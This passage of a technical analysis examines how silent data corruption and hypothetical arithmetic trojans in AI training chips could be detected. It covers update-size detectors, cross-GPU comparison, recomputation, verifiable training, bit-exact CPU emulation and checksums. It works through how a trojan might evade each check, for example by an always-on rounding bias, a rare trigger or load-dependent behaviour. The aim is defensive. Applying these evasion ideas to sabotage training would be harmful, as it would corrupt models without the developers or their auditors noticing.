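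In tests with simulated faults about once every 100 steps, the final loss of a 60-million-parameter model rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and the detector brought it back to 3.50. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 3.26 to 3.34 and returned to 3.26 with the detector. The detector raised no false alarms in the runs without faults and slowed training by about 1%. However, the tests favoured the detector, because the faults flipped high exponent bits and the researchers switched them off whenever the software repeated a step.

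A steady rounding bias would probably escape this detector because it would cause no sudden change in the size of the updates. If the bias were always on, it would also be present during warm-up, when the detector sets its baseline.

Xia and colleagues tested several detectors against faults that corrupted ten values at a time. In a one-billion-parameter model, unprotected training ended with a loss 0.0172 above normal. Watching for loss spikes or for NaN and infinity did not change this increase, but the update-size detector reduced it to 0.0108. That detector worked much better against faults that corrupted 100,000 values, which made the unprotected run diverge. With the detector, the run finished only 0.0054 above normal.

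The researchers' own system, TrainSDC, relies partly on comparing each GPU with the median of the other GPUs. The table shows how often this comparison detected simulated faults in two models, at a sensitive setting and at the stricter setting the researchers chose.

| Model and setting | False alarms in 200 clean steps | Faults caught, 10 wrong values | Faults caught, 100,000 wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
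| Llama 3.2 1B, sensitive | 33 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chosen | 0 | 17 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, sensitive | 17 | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, chosen | 0 | 7 of 48 | 32 of 48 |

At the chosen setting, the comparison missed most of the small faults, even though flipping four random bits in each value often causes errors far larger than rounding does. It raised no false alarms in 200 steps, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean more than 6,000 false alarms in a run of 450,000 steps.

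Comparing workers is a poor way to catch errors in queries and keys, because softmax hides their immediate effects. TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice and checks that short fingerprints of the two results match. This catches intermittent faults, but would miss a circuit that makes the same error both times.

Companies that train at scale have also moved towards combining an alarm with a check. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, say that existing online detectors are either resource-intensive or inaccurate for language models. Their system, AEGIS, has a "sensor" stage and a "verifier" stage. ByteDance also uses a tool that replays the exact workload that raised suspicion, and Zheng and colleagues report that it has dealt with 40 SDC incidents in production.

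### Errors that never become NaN

The most common automatic check looks only for NaN or infinity in the loss. When it finds one, the software skips the weight update and halves the factor by which it scales up the loss to protect small gradients. Tyagi and colleagues tested this check against their simulated hardware defects and found four kinds of failure:

- The loss spikes and recovers.
- The loss spikes repeatedly and then keeps getting worse.
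- The loss ends up too high without any NaN.
- The weights drift while the loss looks normal.

The check can respond to the first two but not to the others, which keep every number finite. Among FP16 runs that did not diverge, perplexity ended up as much as 600% above normal. In BF16 the worst case was about 400%, and in FP8 it was under 1%. The check kept many runs from crashing, but it missed some badly damaged FP16 models.

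FP8 had no failures of the two hidden kinds, but that is little evidence against a trojan that biases rounding. The trojan's errors would be ordinary finite values, which the check would not detect.

### Causes and signs

The last column of the table lists tampering that could plausibly produce the same sign as a benign cause. These are inferences that no one has tested.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Tampering that could share the sign |
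|---|---|---|
| A batch meets vulnerable weights | spike may disappear when replayed from an earlier checkpoint | alteration triggered by certain data |
| Adam's average lags | updates grow for several steps after the gradient or learning rate rises | triggered alteration that enlarges gradients |
| Attention scores grow | scores and weight norms rise gradually | rounding bias that keeps pushing in one direction |
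| Output logits drift | growing gap between BF16 logits and the same logits in FP32 | coarser or biased rounding in the matrix unit |
| Numbers overflow | infinity or NaN, skipped updates | alteration of exponent bits |
| Software bug | same failure on many chips, stops when the code changes | always-on alteration that the new code happens to avoid |
| Accidental chip fault | one worker departs from the others, or scores jump in a single step | alteration of one chip or one batch of chips |

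The software row is easy to misread because a new attention routine can stop the spikes even if the old one had no bug. The new routine may use different instructions and so bypass an altered circuit. Two FP8 instructions on the H100, for example, use different adders.

Only the last row points specifically to hardware, and even that doesn't establish tampering, because chips regularly fail by accident. Searches have found no documented arithmetic trojan in a training chip.

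### A strong sign and an unlikely cause

An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference in frequency matters. Suppose that out of a million loss spikes, 100 come from tampered chips, 20,000 from accidental hardware faults and the rest from the model, the data or the software. Suppose also that a sign such as a sudden jump in attention scores appears in half of the spikes with a hardware cause and in 5% of the others.

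| Cause | Spikes | Spikes with the sign | Share of all spikes with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 100 | 50 | 0.08% |
| Accidental hardware fault | 20,000 | 10,000 | 17% |
| Model, data or software | 979,900 | 48,995 | 83% |

The sign is ten times as likely under tampering as under an ordinary cause, but it raises the probability of tampering only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,200. It also raises the probability of an accidental hardware fault from 2% to 17%, which is a good reason to test the chip.

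More signs of the same kind would do little to identify tampering. If a spike showed three independent signs, the probability of an accidental fault would be about 95%, and that of tampering would still be below 0.5%. The signs make a hardware cause more likely but can't distinguish tampering from an accidental fault, because they are equally common in both. In practice, the signs aren't independent, since one bad gradient can raise the gradient norm, the update size and then the loss.

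Information from outside the logs could change the starting estimate. If a credible warning about a supplier led the developer to estimate that 1% of spikes came from tampering, the same single sign would raise that to about 8%. Most of the increase over the original 0.08% would come from the warning.

### From suspicion to intent

Some patterns justify an investigation, such as a worker whose results repeatedly differ from the others', or a step that gives a clearly different result when rerun, even though the software should have reproduced the first result exactly. An investigator would need the checkpoint, the batch, the random seeds, the software versions and a record of which chip did which part of the work. Many teams discard some of this when they restart a run, so a later test may be unable to recreate the conditions that caused the spike.

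A normal log isn't proof of sound hardware either, since a trojan could make a model worse without ever causing a spike.

If the investigation finds a circuit that returns wrong numbers, the cause could be wear, a manufacturing defect, a design mistake or sabotage. The training log would record the same values in each case. Showing intent would require evidence of how the fault got there, such as a change in the design files that no engineer can account for, or a difference between the approved layout and the finished chip.

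## What can recomputation prove about the hardware?

Repeating a calculation can prove that a chip returned a wrong number, but it can't prove that the chip has no trojan. Matching results show only that both runs gave the same answer on those inputs, possibly because both used the same altered arithmetic. Which trojans a match rules out therefore depends on which machine repeats the work. Researchers built the methods below to catch accidental faults or dishonest cloud providers. Nobody has tried them on a real trojan in a training chip, so this section's claims about trojans are inferences.

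| Machine that repeats the work | What a mismatch can reveal | What goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip | intermittent faults, triggers that depend on time or a counter | any error the circuit makes every time |
| Another chip of the same design | one bad chip or one altered batch | any alteration in the design |
| Another vendor's chip | alterations larger than the normal differences between vendors | smaller alterations |
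| A CPU that imitates the chip bit for bit | any departure from the imitated rules | alterations that are already in those rules |

### Two copies of the same mistake

Repeating part of the work on the same chip can add little to training time. TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice, and in tests by Xia and colleagues, this and the system's other checks slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. The method assumes that a fault is temporary and will not affect both calculations identically, which is reasonable for accidents but wrong for most trojans. A circuit that always rounds down will round both copies down, and a trigger that responds to certain numbers will fire twice because the numbers are the same.

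Repeating the computation on the same chip might still expose a trigger that depends on a counter, a clock or the temperature, since the chip would probably be in a different state the second time.

A tester can also learn more from the same chip by changing the inputs in a way that has a predictable effect. Truncation and round-to-nearest treat positive and negative numbers alike, so multiplying −A by B should give exactly the negative of AB. A circuit that always rounds down would fail this test. Doubling A should double every output, unless a number leaves the format's range, and it would change the exponents, which a trojan's trigger might depend on. These tests follow from the rounding rules, not from any published audit. They would miss a bias that shrinks positive and negative numbers equally, and an untampered AMD MI300 would sometimes fail the first test because it rounds down at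 one point.

Recomputing on a second chip of the same design helps when the problem is confined to one chip or one batch. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that runs a small language-model training job on its nodes and compares the results with stored correct values. If the alteration is in the chip design and the stored values came from chips of that design, they would contain it too. Such a common-mode error is hard to catch because even 16,000 chips would return identical wrong bits, and a majority vote would accept them.

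The same limit applies to methods that repeat work during the training run. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a shadow replica, an extra group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step and compares the gradients. In a run with 1,000 groups, this would require about 0.1% more hardware and check each group once every 1,000 steps. They compare the idea to how Google trained Gemini, when it scanned for faults on standby machines and replayed suspicious calculations exactly.

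*SpareTrain* (2026) goes further and duplicates the whole computation. According to Xia and colleagues, it reduces the overhead by using idle GPU time and activation checkpointing. Checkpointing, a common way to save memory, discards activations after the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass, so the software only has to compare the two results.

All of these methods help against accidental faults, which are a real problem. Ma and colleagues cite *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (2023), an account from the AI company Adept, among earlier reports of faulty hardware that produced NaN or made training worse.

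### Making different chips agree

A chip from another vendor is unlikely to contain the same trojan, but it also rounds differently. The simplest comparison accepts small differences, but any tolerance wide enough for two chips without trojans will also accept a trojan whose errors stay within it. The rounding errors that ruined the GPT-2 run were each at most half an ulp. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could exploit ordinary numerical differences to make unnoticed harmful changes. This risk is the main reason to require results that match bit for bit.

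Research on verifiable training aims to help clients check whether someone they paid to train a model did it properly. It has found ways to get identical bits from different GPUs. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), an auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU. The trainer and auditor both calculate in FP64 and round to FP32 after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results.

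Some differences remain because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a midpoint. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value lies near a midpoint, and the auditor copies that choice. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They estimate that an earlier method, which compared saved weights at every step, would need more than 140 times as much storage and would still make some errors.

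If the trainer's chip is suspect, the log creates a weakness, because an auditor who copies the recorded rounding choices also copies any bias in them. To guard against this, the auditor could accept a recorded choice only when their own FP64 value lies almost exactly at the midpoint. The potential harm is small, because the bias would affect only the last bit of an FP32 number.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, remove the differences by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, makes large matrix products less than 30% slower and makes training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 about 60% slower. The client hires at least two providers to do the same training, which at least doubles the total cost. If their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong:

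1. The providers send hashes (short fingerprints) of their saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. They repeat that stretch of training with more frequent checkpoints until they reach the step where they diverged. With 20 checkpoints per round, this means repeating less than 6% of the run.
3. They send hashes of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one with the same inputs but different outputs.
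4. The referee recalculates that single operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but the method starts a dispute only when the providers disagree. Two honest providers with the same tampered chips would return the same wrong model, and the client would accept it.

Both methods probably also bypass the low-precision matrix unit, where the trojan would be. A library that produces the same bits on every GPU can hardly use the Tensor Cores for addition, because different generations group their additions differently. It presumably uses the general-purpose cores, and FP64 calculations don't go through the low-precision matrix unit either. Training this way would avoid a trojan in that unit without detecting it, and would lose most of the speed that makes these chips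 worth buying. Both papers describe tests only on NVIDIA GPUs, so they do not show exact agreement between vendors.

Cryptographic proofs would let the client check the result without a second training run. But Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

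### Imitating the chip bit by bit

An auditor can check the matrix unit during ordinary training by imitating the GPU's arithmetic on another machine, without changing how the GPU runs. Badash and colleagues do this on a CPU with a system called Hawkeye, which must first determine the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

The researchers feed the unit 16 products and a running total. They choose a group of these 17 numbers, make its members large (around 2²⁰) with a sum of exactly zero, and set all the other numbers to 2⁻²⁰. Then they repeat the calculation with the group set to zero. If the chip adds the group by itself first, the large numbers cancel and both runs give the same result. Otherwise, the small numbers are lost when added to the large ones, and the results differ. Of all the possible groups, only the running total and the first eight products gave matching results on an A100.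 This showed that the A100 adds in two stages, starting with those nine numbers.

Further tests reveal how many bits the unit keeps, which way it rounds, when it normalizes and how it treats extremely small numbers. The researchers then write these rules into a CPU program. The program covers FP16, BF16 and one FP8 format, and NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations.

The paper's introduction claims exact matches on products of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but its results section reports exact matches only for 100,000 random 16 by 16 products and gives only running times for the larger size. The larger claim is plausible, because a large product is a chain of small ones. One product of the larger size took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple laptop processor, depending on the format. That is far too slow to follow a training run, but it is only about 3 microseconds per output, so checking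 a random sample of outputs takes little time.

The auditor also has to know the order in which the software passed the tiles to the GPU. Khattak and Mikaitis do not try to reproduce the order used by NVIDIA's software in their software models. They note that this software may have many methods and picks one according to the shape and format of the matrices. Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work, so nobody has yet audited a whole training step this way.

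A more basic limit is that the CPU program, like any model fitted to the chips, would include an always-on alteration as one of its rules, so the comparison would not reveal it. A triggered alteration is easier to expose. The trigger probably would not fire during the tests, so the CPU program would contain only the clean rules. The GPU's altered outputs would then differ from the program's when the auditor compared them on real training data.

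Khattak and Mikaitis' experience with their models shows how people might respond to such a mismatch. Their first models, based only on targeted tests, disagreed with the V100 on 22.5% of random FP16 inputs and with the H100 on 13%, because the models lacked a rule about when products are normalized. After the researchers fixed this, a user reported another mismatch, involving extremely small numbers. In one test range, from −2⁻⁷⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰, the original A100 model had been wrong only 0.006% of the time. The researchers found that the chip limits how low an exponent can go during alignment, and added that rule to the model.

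Their explanation makes sense, because several generations have nearly the same limit. But someone who expects honest hardware will look for a rule to explain each mismatch, and might accept a trojan as another quirk. A secret trigger should at least look more arbitrary than a limit on exponents.

### How many results does an auditor need?

An always-on bias is easy to measure even without knowing the chip's rules. The auditor calculates the same product in a more precise format, such as FP64 on a CPU, and subtracts the two results. Rounding to nearest leaves random errors with a spread of 0.29 ulp, so the average of n errors has a spread of 0.29/√n ulp. For a bias of 0.001 ulp to stand out at five times that spread, the auditor needs

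n = (5 × 0.29 / 0.001)²,

or about 2.1 million outputs. A single 4,096 by 4,096 product has 16.8 million. These outputs share rows and columns, so their errors may not be fully independent, and a careful auditor would use several products.

Truncation makes the result harder to interpret. By the earlier estimate, a genuine H100 loses about 150 FP32 ulps when it adds 1,000 positive terms. A BF16 ulp is 65,536 times as large as an FP32 ulp, so after rounding to BF16 the outputs are on average 0.0023 BF16 ulp too low. A genuine H100 would therefore fail a test for a bias of 0.001 BF16 ulp. The auditor has to subtract the loss that the known truncation rules predict, or choose inputs that make it cancel.

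When the products have random signs, truncation errors average out, but errors from rounding down do not. An H100 altered to round down would lose an estimated 125 or so FP32 ulps over 1,000 products, as calculated earlier, which is 0.0019 ulp in BF16. About 580,000 BF16 outputs would be enough to detect this loss. If the auditor could read the totals in FP32, a handful would be enough, because their random spread is only a few ulps.

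Comparing exact bits needs far fewer outputs than the averaging test, provided the auditor knows the right answer. Suppose an altered circuit returns the next number up in a fraction p of its results. The average error is p ulp, so the averaging test needs about 2.1/p² outputs. An exact comparison needs to find only one altered output. The chance of finding at least one in k random checks is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which reaches 95% when k is about 3/p.

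| Share of results altered | Outputs needed to see the average shift | Outputs needed for an exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 131,072 | 36 billion | 390,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.1 trillion | 3 million |

The third row corresponds to a circuit that rounds every tie up, instead of half of them, when converting FP32 to BF16. About one number in 65,536 is a tie, meaning it lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring BF16 values, so the circuit would change about one result in 131,072. An averaging test would almost certainly miss this. The change could still cause harm, because the calculation that destroyed the GPT-2 run produced many values at or very near a tie.

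At 3 microseconds per output, the three million exact checks in the last row would take a CPU about nine seconds. Even if the trojan altered only one output in a billion, the checks would take less than three hours.

These figures assume that the auditor samples from the work the chip did. A trigger can be an exact pattern that almost never appears in random test data. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with the GPUs on sets of up to 100 million random inputs, but they calculate that a single FP8 operation with 16 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. The auditor therefore needs matrices saved from the training run and the GPU's outputs for them.

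If the alterations all fall in one step out of every 1,000, checking millions of outputs from a single step will probably find nothing. The auditor would have to sample about 3,000 different steps to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

Rare but large errors are the hardest to find by sampling. In the one-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues trained, about one fault per step, with ten wrong values per fault, raised the final loss by 0.017. If a step contained 1,000 products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, ten wrong values would be one output in 1.7 billion. Recalculating all 1,000 products would take one CPU about 13 hours. Small errors would have to be much more frequent to do similar damage, so they would be easier to find by sampling.

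### A checksum for every output

Checksums, used in a method called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), can check every output for large errors with little extra computation. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices A and B, where one row of A is (2, 3) and the rows of B are (1, 4) and (5, 2). The corresponding row of the product is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The chip can get the same total by first adding up each row of B, which gives 5 and 7, and then calculating 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If the two totals differ, the computation contains an error.

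For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the checksum adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. But the chip rounds at different points along the two routes, so the totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The check must allow for this. Ma and colleagues raise an alarm when the difference is greater than

k · u · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖.

Here, k is the number of products in each sum, and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the number format. ‖A‖ is the largest row sum of A after dropping the minus signs, and ‖B‖ is the same for B.

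This tolerance is wide because it covers the worst case. If both matrices contain random numbers with a typical size of 1, an output is typically about 64, while the FP32 tolerance is more than 5,000. A single wrong output would have to be off by about 80 times its normal size to raise an alarm. A bias of 0.01 BF16 ulp in every output would change a row's total by only about 12, so checksums with this tolerance would not detect a rounding trojan of this kind.

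These checks also did poorly against accidental faults. Ma and colleagues applied the check to every linear layer of an eight-layer model in FP32, on nodes known to be faulty. It raised frequent alarms only on Node 14, and few or none on the others. The researchers suggest that the errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the tolerance, that they may have occurred outside the matrix products, or that the extra work may have put less load on the chips and so prevented some of the faults.

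In BF16, the same check raised false alarms on healthy nodes. Ma and colleagues explain that the mathematics behind the tolerance requires k · u to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, k · u is 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. This doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because with a value that high the check should not have raised any alarms on healthy nodes. The two totals on a healthy chip can hardly differ by more than twice ‖A‖ · ‖B‖, and the tolerance would be 32 times ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. Perhaps the BF16 test used the FP32 tolerance.

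Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation may be the best way to detect these faults reliably, but their experiments show that checking can also change what the chip does. When they compared the output of every block during training, Node 14 made errors very rarely over 4,000 steps. When they compared results only once per step, its gradients were wrong at every step, probably because the less frequent comparisons kept the chip busier. A trojan's trigger could depend on load in the same way. An auditor can reduce this risk by saving a sample of inputs and outputs while the chip runs at full speed, and doing the slow recomputation later on another machine.
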